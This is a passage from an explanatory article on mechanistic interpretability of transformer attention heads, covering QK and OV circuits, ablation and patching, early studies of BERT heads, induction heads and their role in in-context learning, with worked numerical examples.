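# Why attention heads are treated as interpretable units: induction heads and retrieval heads in language models

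## What is an attention head, and why study it as a unit?

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. Each head moves information between positions in a text. For each word, it assigns weights to the earlier words and adds a transformed mixture of their information to the model's record for that word. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, puts the number of heads in a 70-billion-parameter model in the thousands.

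Some heads appear to have a function that researchers can name. Induction heads continue patterns that occurred earlier in the text, and retrieval heads copy requested facts out of a long document. Such findings have made the head a common unit of explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. They also suggest practical uses, since someone who knows what a head does might switch it off, strengthen it or reserve memory for it.

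The architecture makes each head a separate component, but only experiments can show whether training has given a head a single, nameable function.

### From text to logits

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept at each token position. The model then applies a stack of layers, each containing a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). The heads and the MLP both read from the stream and add their results to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

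In a standard transformer, an earlier token can influence a later prediction only through attention heads, because the feed-forward blocks and the final step work on each position separately. In-context learning therefore depends on attention heads. This is a model's use of earlier text in the prompt to predict or perform better, with no change to its weights. For example, a model that sees three English words with their French translations, and then translates a fourth, has learned the task in context. Attention heads carried whatever information it used from the first three examples to the fourth.

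### What one head computes

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the attention equations that are still the canonical form. Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$. A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, whose entries come from training. At position $i$ the head multiplies $x_i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query. It also multiplies the vector at every position $j$, up to and including $i$, by $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d_{\text{head}}$, is the score of position $j$:

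$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The weights make up the head's attention pattern, and researchers say that position $i$ "attends to" the positions with large weights. The head uses the pattern to mix the values $W_V x_j$, then projects the mixture back to the size of the residual stream:

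$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ helps with training. If the entries of the query and key behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{\text{head}}$, so scores tend to be larger in magnitude when $d_{\text{head}}$ is large. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push softmax into a range where the training signal nearly vanishes. Restricting attention to positions up to $i$ stops a text-generating model from using tokens it has yet to predict.

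The four matrices act in two pairs. The score depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, and what the head adds depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through the product $W_O W_V$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their analysis on this split in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The query and key weights form the QK circuit, which determines which positions the head attends to, and the value and output weights form the OV circuit, which determines what the head adds from those positions.

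Because a head's QK and OV circuits are separate, a model with a single attention layer can make predictable errors. Suppose the current token is "in" and "keep" came earlier. The QK circuit sets how strongly "in" attends to "keep". The OV circuit sets which next tokens become likelier when a position attends to "keep", and these are the same whatever the current token is. A head that promotes the last word of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote the last word of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors when they read the weights of their small models.

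In larger models, tables of single tokens capture less of what a head does. An informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) restates both circuits in terms of features, directions in a model's activity that each represent one recognisable property of the text. In a copying head, the OV circuit turns a feature for "this token is X" into one that makes the model output X. In a head that attends to the previous token, the OV circuit turns the same feature into one for "the token before this was X".

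### Two heads with small numbers

In this example, a text has two tokens and the residual stream has three numbers per position, with $x_1 = (4, 0, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0, 2, 0)$. The layer has two heads, A and B, each with $d_{\text{head}} = 1$. We follow the calculation at position 2.

Head A's query is 0.55 times the second number at the current position, which gives 1.1. Its key is 0.25 times the first number, which gives 1 at position 1 and 0 at position 2. The scores are therefore 1.1 and 0, and softmax turns them into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. Head A's value is the first number, 4 at position 1 and 0 at position 2, so the mixture is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. The output weights place this in the third slot, giving (0, 0, 3).

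Head B's query weights are zero, so both its scores are 0 and each position gets a weight of 0.5. Its value is the second number at each position, which is 0 at position 1 and 2 at position 2, so the mixture is 1. Its output weights turn that into (1, 0, −1).

The layer adds both outputs to what was already there:

$$(0, 2, 0) + (0, 0, 3) + (1, 0, -1) = (1, 2, 2)$$

Both heads read the stream as it stood before the layer, so neither used the other's output. Deleting head A's term therefore leaves head B's unchanged, and position 2 then holds (1, 2, −1).

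Later parts of the model also respond to the removal of head A. Suppose that a later neuron reads the third number and, if it is positive, adds that number to the first slot. The neuron adds 2 in the intact model and nothing without head A. The two runs now differ by (2, 0, 3), although head A itself wrote only (0, 0, 3). The measured change in the model's final output therefore combines the head's own contribution with the later responses.

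Deleting a head's term in this way is zero-ablation. Mean-ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many texts instead, and so keeps whatever the head adds on every text alike. Activation patching replaces the output with the one that the same head produced in another run of the model. If head A's average output is (0, 0, 2), and its output on some other text is (0, 0, 5), the interventions give these results:

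| Run | Head A | Head B | Position 2 after the layer | Later neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (0, 0, 3) | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 2, 2) | 2 |
| Zero-ablation | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 2, −1) | 0 |
| Mean-ablation | (0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 2, 1) | 1 |
| Patching | (0, 0, 5) | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 2, 4) | 4 |

Patching can show what information a head carries if the two texts differ in only one respect. An experimenter might run a model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then copy one head's output from the Italian run into the French one. If the prediction moves from Paris towards Rome, the head carried something about the country. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives a common measure of this effect, which divides the shift the patch causes by the whole difference between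 the two runs. A value near 1 means the patch reproduced most of the difference. The value can also exceed 1 or fall below 0, which makes it awkward to interpret.

### The structural case for heads

Vaswani and colleagues did not write attention as a sum over heads. In their version the model joins the mixtures from all heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is the same calculation. If one cuts the large matrix into blocks, one for each head, the product becomes a sum:

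$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \dots$$

Here $r^1$ is the mixture of values from head 1, and $W_O^1$ is that head's block of the matrix. The joined form runs faster, but the sum is easier to reason about, and the two are exactly equal in a large model as well as in the toy layer above. The one complication is that most transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, a step called layer normalisation, so removing a head also changes how the rest of the stream is scaled.

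Each head also has its own attention pattern. A layer with twelve heads can gather information from twelve different sets of positions at once, whereas a single head would have to average them. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as their reason for using several heads. It also means that researchers can study where one head attends without having to separate its pattern from those of the other heads in its layer.

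The remaining structural argument is that each head uses only a small part of the residual stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a head often works with 64 or 128. Elhage and colleagues typically used models with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each and a stream of 768. For one such head, the matrix $W_O W_V$ is 768 × 768, but its rank is at most 64. The head can therefore write only within a fixed 64-dimensional subspace of the stream, and its values can reflect only 64 of the stream's dimensions. The matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ has the same rank limit. As a result, two heads can read and write in different subspaces and hardly affect each other.

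These are good reasons to start with heads, but they do not show that heads and functions match one to one. A model's designer chooses the number and size of its heads before training, and training then adjusts the weights to improve predictions. Nothing in that process rewards giving each head its own function. A head with 64 dimensions has room for several unrelated operations, and several heads can share one operation.

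Elhage and colleagues describe some of the difficulties themselves. A head may show no sign of a function because another head already performs it. A head may also pass on information that a head in an earlier layer has moved, and the two then act more like a single unit, called a "virtual attention head". The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. Elhage and colleagues also consider ordinary heads too large for some jobs, such as tracking whether a text is in the first or third person, which requires moving very little information.

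"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" bases its detailed results on models with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Even in these simple models, a programming error at first hid some of the interactions between heads, according to a later correction to the paper.

In many current models, heads are also slightly less separate because they share keys and values. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them at every step. This store, the KV cache, takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. Grouped-query attention, which Meta's Llama 3 uses, shrinks the cache by having several heads share one set of keys and values. With 32 heads in 8 groups, the cache is a quarter of its former size. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share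 a single set. Each head keeps its own queries and output weights, and therefore its own attention pattern and its own term in the sum, so ablating one head works as before. But the heads in a group draw their keys and values from the same narrow part of the residual stream, and editing the shared key or value weights changes all of them.

### What would make a head interpretable

A label such as "copying head" is a hypothesis about what a component does. To count as an interpretation, it needs to specify a function precisely enough to be proved wrong. It should then predict what the head does on inputs that weren't used to form the hypothesis, and intervening on the head should change the model's behaviour as that function implies.

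An attention pattern alone cannot meet this standard because a head's output depends on the attention weights multiplied by the values. A head can put nearly all its weight on a token and still write almost nothing if that token's value is small. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads sometimes use certain tokens as this kind of resting position when no token matches. Singh also cautions against treating attention weights as a causal explanation.

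Barez and colleagues express the requirement for intervention as measurable quantities. Necessity is the share of the model's performance on a task that disappears when the component is ablated. If removing a head that supposedly copies names cuts accuracy on a name-copying task from 90% to 45%, its necessity is 1 − 45/90 = 0.5. Specificity is the damage on the target task divided by the total damage across all the tasks tested. If the same ablation also lowers arithmetic accuracy by 5 points and leaves grammar accuracy unchanged, specificity is 45 / (45 + 5 + 0) = 0.9. They recommend repeating the ablation on random components of the same size, because removing almost any component may do some harm.

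To test sufficiency, researchers instead replace everything outside the component with reference activity and measure how much performance remains. A single head usually does badly on this test because it needs earlier parts of the model to supply its input and later parts to use its output. The test therefore suits circuits, which are sets of components that work together, better than single heads. Barez and colleagues note that strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to achieve even for circuits, because models often have several redundant routes to the same behaviour.

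To test whether an explanation helps with prediction, they propose giving it to one group of people but not another, then asking both groups to predict the model's behaviour on held-out inputs. If the explanation does not improve the predictions, its readers have learned nothing usable about the model from it, even if they found it persuasive.

### Three studies from 2019

Based on example attention patterns, Vaswani and colleagues wrote in 2017 that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks". Two years later, several groups tried to measure this.

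Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, studied BERT, a transformer that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. Their version has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. For each head and each word, they took the other word that received the most attention weight and checked it against the grammatical annotations of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Their baseline was a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

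One head in BERT linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for the baseline. Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, against 51.7%. For the parts of compound nouns, the best head scored 70.4%, almost the same as the baseline's 70.2%. No single head handled grammar as a whole, and the best one reached only 34.5% across all relations, against 26.3% for a rule that always picks the next word. A small classifier trained on the patterns of all the heads, with some information about the words themselves, reached 77%. Much of BERT's grammatical information is therefore spread across many heads.

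Clark and colleagues also found that heavy attention to a token can have little effect on the output. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention went to a separator token that marks the end of a stretch of text. The direct-object head, for instance, mostly attended to this token when the current word was not a noun. They calculated that small changes in this attention would change BERT's output very little, and suggested that heads attend to the separator to avoid having an effect when their function does not apply.

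Their evidence for the grammatical heads is that the attention weights match the annotations. They did not test what BERT loses when a head is removed. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of early work on BERT, reports a competing hypothesis that even the relation between verb and object depends on a combination of heads, though the evidence for it was only qualitative.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without first identifying what each one did. They studied BERT and an English-to-French translation model with 96 heads in its encoder, the part that processes the source sentence. They zero-ablated the encoder heads one at a time and measured translation quality in BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and half of those improved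 it.

Although most heads were dispensable individually, Michel and colleagues could not remove most of them together without harming performance. Starting with the heads that seemed least important, they could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT with no noticeable loss. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. A few layers also needed more than one head. When the translation model kept only the best head in its last layer of attention from the output sentence to the source sentence, it lost 13.56 of its 36.05 BLEU points.

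Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, classified attention heads by function and also removed heads from the model. They studied translation models with 48 encoder heads. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position, in practice a neighbouring word, at least 90% of the time. They called it syntactic if it identified a given grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a positional baseline. They also found a first-layer head that attended to the rarest words in a sentence. To remove heads, they attached an adjustable gate to each one and continued training the encoder with a penalty on open gates.

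In an English-to-Russian model, Voita and colleagues closed the gates on 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. The positional and syntactic heads were the last to go, and a version with 17 heads left still had every function they had identified. This is better evidence that the functions matter than a matching attention pattern, since it ties them to translation quality. It is weaker evidence about individual heads, because the encoder kept learning while the gates closed. As heads were removed, some functions "drifted" to other heads, and positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well.

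## How does an induction head complete a repeated pattern?

When part of an earlier sequence recurs, an induction head makes the model more likely to continue it as before. If the text has already contained "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

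An induction head can complete a repeated pair of tokens even if the two never occurred together in training. This is one reason Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning.

### Two heads in sequence

The opening of *Harry Potter*, which Olsson and colleagues used as an example, introduces "Mr and Mrs Dursley" and later comes to "Mrs" again. Suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. Two heads in different layers then produce the prediction "Dursley":

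1. At "Dursley", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before, "Mrs", and adds a transformed copy of its vector to the residual stream. A head that does this at every position is a previous-token head. The stream at "Dursley" now holds the token itself and, in a separate subspace, the information that "Mrs" preceded it.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, computes its key at "Dursley" from that separate subspace. The key therefore represents "Mrs".
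3. At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query represents the current token. Query and key match, so "Dursley" gets a high score and most of the attention.
4. The induction head's OV circuit reads the token at the attended position, "Dursley", and raises its logit.

The link between the two heads is an example of K-composition, in which an earlier head's output enters a later head's keys. Write $P$ for the previous-token head's product $W_O W_V$, and assume that this head puts all its attention on the preceding token. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the induction head's score for "Dursley" is

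$$s = (W_Q x_{\text{Mrs}})\cdot(W_K x_{\text{Dursley}}) + (W_Q x_{\text{Mrs}})\cdot(W_K P\, x_{\text{Mrs}})$$

The second term comes from K-composition, and it dominates in an induction head. After training, the combined matrix $W_Q^\top W_K P$ tends to give a large positive number when the same token is on both sides. The word "Dursley" appears only in the first term, so it hardly affects where the head attends, though it does determine what the head writes.

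This mechanism should cause errors when a text breaks an earlier pattern, and Olsson and colleagues found an example. They compared a model's predictions before and after the stage of training in which induction heads form. The later version was better at predicting repeated phrases such as "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

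### Tests on trained models

In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a direct test of this account. Redwood's researchers studied two-layer models without feed-forward blocks. They replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of the damage from ablating the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the preceding token avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token of the text avoided about 65%, and including matches on the last two tokens avoided another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution therefore depended on attention that these rules leave out.

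In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) found both kinds of head in larger models. Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, has a previous-token head in layer 3 and an induction head in layer 4. In several models, ablating small groups of three to six induction heads did far more damage than ablating random heads in the same layers. However, the test was hard because it hid one repeated pair of random tokens in a sequence of 256. The three largest models scored only 1.0% to 4.8% even when intact, so ablation could only remove a weak ability.

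In a production model, the match can involve more than token identity. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. At "Sally", a group of heads turned a feature for "Aunt" into one for "the last token was Aunt", much as the two-head account predicts.

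In the heads that attended from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally", the scores also reflected whether a token was a name and whether it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally" in a selected 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. In a second text, with "Aunt Mary Sue" and then "Aunt Mary", a literal match on "Mary" and the broader match on aunts' names independently added to the score.

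Some models also form induction heads without K-composition. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a circuit that works through the later head's queries, a mechanism they call Q-composition. An earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies its position. The induction head's query shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to "Dursley". This works only if the residual stream contains information about positions.

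*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) describes a circuit that uses both kinds of composition in masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens from the text on either side. The token at the current position is hidden and cannot supply the query, so an earlier head has to bring in a neighbouring token instead. Heads that do the same job can therefore depend on different earlier computations.

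### How softmax weights the match

Suppose that the match at "Dursley" has a score of 8 and that every other position has a score of 0. Softmax compares $e^8 \approx 2981$ with $e^0 = 1$ for each of the others. Against five other positions, the match receives

$$\frac{2981}{2981 + 5} \approx 0.998$$

of the attention. Against 1,000 others it receives

$$\frac{2981}{2981 + 1000} \approx 0.75$$

The quality of the match is the same in both cases. The larger number of other positions accounts for the whole difference, and in longer texts the effect is severe:

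| Other positions, all with score 0 | Attention on a match with score 8 | Score needed for 90% of the attention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.998 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 13.7 |

For the relevant token to keep the same share of attention, its score must rise with the logarithm of the number of competing tokens. In a text 100 times as long, the score must be about 4.6 points higher. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives this requirement in general and shows that if the gap between the relevant token's score and the others stays fixed, its share falls towards zero as the text gets longer.

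In this example, the lost attention is spread evenly across the competitors. With 1,000 competitors, each gets only about 0.00025, and "Dursley" still gets far more than any other position. The head's push towards "Dursley" becomes weaker, so other parts of the model can more easily outweigh it. In real texts the spread is less even, because some of the other positions will have scores well above 0.

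Researchers have tried to fix this by changing softmax. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) calls the problem "attention fading" and proposes a replacement function. Models trained with it could retrieve key information reasonably accurately from texts up to ten times as long as those in training. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a family of alternatives that can keep attention on a few positions however long the text becomes, whereas ordinary softmax must eventually spread attention out if the scores stay within fixed limits.

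Some spreading of attention is useful, though. If "Mrs Dursley" has occurred twice and "Mrs Potter" once, three positions match the current "Mrs" equally well. A head that used only this match would give two thirds of its attention to "Dursley" and one third to "Potter", in effect counting how often each name followed "Mrs". Counting works badly when exact matches are rare, as they usually are if the match must cover several tokens.

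D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that an induction circuit with moderate scores improves on counting. They studied artificial sequences in which each token depends on the $k$ tokens before it. In their construction, $k$ heads in the first layer copy the last $k$ tokens to each position, and one head in the second layer compares these with the current context. Each matching token adds $\beta$ to the score, so a position has weight $e^{2\beta}$ if two tokens match, $e^{\beta}$ if one does, and 1 if none do.

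Suppose $k = 2$ and the text now ends in "dear Mrs". Earlier, "dear Mrs Potter" occurred once, "Mrs Dursley" occurred ten times after words other than "dear", and 100 other positions match neither word. With $\beta = 3$, the exact match has a weight of about 403 and each partial match has a weight of about 20, so "Potter" gets 57% of the attention and "Dursley" gets 29%. With $\beta = 6$, "Potter" gets over 97%.

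Older statistical language models blended long and short contexts in a similar way, a technique called smoothing. D'Angelo and colleagues found the predicted attention patterns in transformers trained on their artificial sequences. On those sequences, the models matched or outperformed classical methods based on counts. These results don't show whether heads trained on natural text balance long and short contexts in a similar way.

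### Why one layer is not enough

In an ordinary one-layer model, a head computes the key at "Dursley" from that token and its position alone. The key contains no information about the preceding "Mrs", so it cannot match a query for "Mrs". A head could attend from the second "Mrs" to the first because the tokens match, but copying from there would make "Mrs" more likely as the next token, rather than "Dursley". A one-layer model can still copy an earlier word that often follows "Mrs" in the training data, but it cannot use the fact that the word followed "Mrs" in this text.

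Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this limit into a theorem. In their task, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Let $n$ be the length of the text, $h$ the number of heads, $m$ the size of the vectors and $p$ the number of bits used for each number. A one-layer transformer can solve the task only if

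$$h \times m \times p \geq c\,n$$

for some constant $c$. The size of the model must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. A two-layer transformer can manage with a fixed number of heads, vectors of fixed size and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

The proof turns the model into a way of sending messages. Alice holds a list of $k$ bits, and Bob wants one of them, but Alice does not know which. They form a text from Alice's bits, with Bob putting a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others. The text ends with another question mark, so the correct next token is the bit Bob wants.

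A head in a one-layer model computes a weighted average over all positions. Alice can compute her part of the sums in that average without Bob's tokens and send it to him in roughly $m \times p$ bits per head. Bob adds his part and gets the answer. Since the same message would have let him recover any of the $k$ bits, it must contain at least $k$ bits in total. This argument fails for a two-layer model, because the first layer can mix Alice's tokens with Bob's before the second layer takes its average.

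The theorem describes how size must grow with text length, but it does not rule out a one-layer solution at ordinary lengths. Olsson and colleagues' small models have 12 heads per layer, vectors of 768 numbers and a maximum text length of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits per number, $h \times m \times p$ is about 147,000 for a single layer, well above the text length. The evidence that one-layer models fail in practice comes from training them.

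Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in their ordinary one-layer models. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports that one-layer models also failed on a synthetic matching task. In the two-layer model, previous-token heads appeared in the first layer and induction heads in the second at the same point in training, as the model's error dropped. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough for longer matches, on any fixed number of preceding tokens.

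If the missing ingredient is a key that contains information about the previous token, then supplying it directly should let a single layer do the job. Olsson and colleagues tested this with a change they call the "smeared key". It blends the key at each position with the one before:

$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

During training, the model learns a number $\alpha$ for each head, which the function $\sigma$ converts to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose $\sigma(\alpha) = 0.25$, and a query for "Mrs" scores 8 against the original key at "Mrs" and 0 against all the others. The blended key at "Dursley" then scores 0.75 × 8 = 6, while the one at the first "Mrs" scores 0.25 × 8 = 2. After softmax, "Dursley" gets about 55 times as much attention as "Mrs", without relying on an earlier head.

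With smeared keys, one-layer models developed the improvement in predicting later tokens that ordinary one-layer models lack. Two-layer models with smeared keys developed it earlier in training than ordinary two-layer models did. This supports the explanation of what one-layer models are missing, because smearing the keys adds little beyond that missing piece. The experiment is weaker evidence about large models, which have many layers and can combine heads in other ways.

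### The induction score

Reading a circuit from the weights is difficult in a large model, so researchers usually look for induction heads by their attention. They give the model a sequence of random tokens twice and check whether each token in the second copy attends to the one that followed its first occurrence. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, average these attention weights. If each copy has $N$ tokens, their induction score is

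$$I = \frac{A_{N+1,\,2} + A_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + A_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

The first term in the sum is the attention weight from the first token of the second copy to the second token of the first copy, and each later term moves both positions one token forward. In the sequence A B C D A B C D, the second A should attend to the first B, the second B to the first C, and the second C to the first D. If these three weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is their mean, 0.8. The sum leaves out the final D because the token after the first D belongs to the second copy. Bajaj and colleagues used 1,000 common tokens in random order. Olsson and colleagues' prefix-matching score is similar but uses 25 random tokens repeated four times.

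Testing a head on a repeated sequence of random tokens rules out another explanation for its attention pattern. In ordinary text, a head might attend from "Mrs" to "Dursley" because surnames often follow "Mrs", whether or not "Dursley" had followed it earlier. In a random sequence, the usual statistics of language don't help predict the next token, so the model can predict it only from the earlier copy.

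The score measures only half of the definition, because it depends on the attention pattern, which the QK circuit produces, and would stay the same if the OV circuit wrote nothing useful. Olsson and colleagues therefore measure copying separately. They convert the head's output into changes in the logits and calculate how much of the total increase goes to the attended token. The result ranges from −1, when only other tokens' logits increase, to 1, when only the attended token's logit increases.

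*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looks for the training examples that cause induction heads to form. Its method worked less well when it accounted only for prefix matching than when it accounted for the whole head.

A high induction score also does not guarantee that the model will continue a pattern. Bajaj and colleagues gave several models 500 words in random order, repeated one word from the middle, and measured the probability of the word that had originally followed it. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, this probability was 0.42% with one high-scoring head disabled and 0.02% with 100 disabled. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it stayed between 0.05% and 0.07% throughout, although Llama's average induction score was higher than Qwen's. Disabling random heads usually raised the probability, and Bajaj and colleagues suggest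 that some other heads may counteract the induction heads.

### Heads that translate and match templates

Olsson and colleagues also found heads that pass the random-token test and match less literally in ordinary text. Their examples come from a 40-layer model with about 13 billion parameters:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
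| Template matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

For the translation head, the text was an English sentence about a temple followed by its French and German versions. At each point in a translation, the head tended to attend to the earlier word whose meaning came next. Its attention moved back and forth where the languages differ in word order, so position alone could not explain where it attended.

The translation head has a higher prefix-matching score than the literal copying head, so judged by attention alone it would look like the better example of induction. Its copying score of 0.20 suggests that its output differs. Even when the head attended to the right word, it did not always directly raise the logit of the translation, although its overall contribution favoured the correct words. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process the output further.

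The template-matching head was given lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". The label was 0 for a month with an animal, 1 for a month with a fruit, 2 for a colour with an animal, and 3 for a colour with a fruit. At the colon, the head had to attend to an earlier line of the same type, even if the two lines shared no words. It put about 65% of its attention on correct positions, compared with the roughly 25% expected if attention were spread evenly over earlier labels and the four types were equally common. After "January bird", for instance, it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to a line about a grey bird, which shared a word but had the wrong type.

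These examples are selected, but they show that one head can both copy random tokens and take part in more abstract matching. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their large models, so the examples do not show how much the model's translation depends on that head.

A possible explanation is that the same circuit operates on more abstract information. If earlier layers represent "temple" similarly in English and French, a QK circuit that matches similar vectors will also match the word across languages. Literal copying would then be the special case in which the two tokens are identical. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found support for this in Claude Haiku 3.5, where a head that matches rhymes differs from a literal induction head in its QK circuit but copies in the same way. Translation needs something more, since the model must write a different word from the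 one the head attended to.

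## Do induction heads explain learning from the prompt?

Induction heads explain part of what language models learn from a prompt. They help a model predict the later parts of a long text, where names and phrases recur. A different group, called function-vector heads, matters more when a model learns a task from a few examples, at least in models with over a billion parameters.

Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Later work has narrowed that claim, partly because researchers had used "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

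### The case made in 2022

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as a fall in loss. The loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. They compared the average loss at the 50th token of a text with the average loss at the 500th:

$$\text{gain} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

A model that makes good use of earlier text should predict the 500th token better than the 50th, because it has more text to draw on. If it typically gives the correct token a probability of 0.20 at position 50 and 0.30 at position 500, its loss falls from 1.61 to 1.20, a drop of about 0.4 nats.

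"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It measured the gain from context as how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of the context than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gain rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed almost constant. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve showed a visible bump.

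Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models directly. Besides the smeared-key experiment described earlier, they ablated single heads in their small models more than 50,000 times. In the models without feed-forward blocks, almost all of the gain from the prompt came from induction heads.

Removing most of the other heads made the gain larger, which shows a weakness of the measure. A model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of language or from the preceding text. If an ablation damages that knowledge, the preceding text can help more, so the gain grows even though the model has become worse.

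Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The researchers did no ablations in the large models, where these would have taken a lot of compute. They also noted that large models have room for other heads that combine information across layers. If these form at the same time as induction heads, they could together contribute more than the induction heads. A constant gain also doesn't prove that the mechanism stays the same, since the heads responsible at 5 billion tokens may not be the ones responsible at the end of training.

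### Why the heads form abruptly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated what produces the sudden change by training two-layer models without feed-forward blocks on a small artificial task. Each sequence contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a third image of one of the same two characters, which the model had to label. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model could not memorise them. Accuracy stayed near 50% for a while, as the model guessed between the two labels in the sequence, then rose quickly to almost 100% as induction heads formed.

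Singh and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the computation fixed at their ideal values from the start, a method they call clamping. They concluded that the model has to learn three parts of the circuit: the previous-token head, the induction head's matching, and the induction head's copying. When any two of these were fixed, the model learned the third fairly smoothly. The plateau and sudden improvement appeared when the model had to learn several parts together.

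A simplified version of their mathematical illustration shows why. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ measure how well the model performs the three parts, with 1 as the ideal, and suppose that the loss depends on their product:

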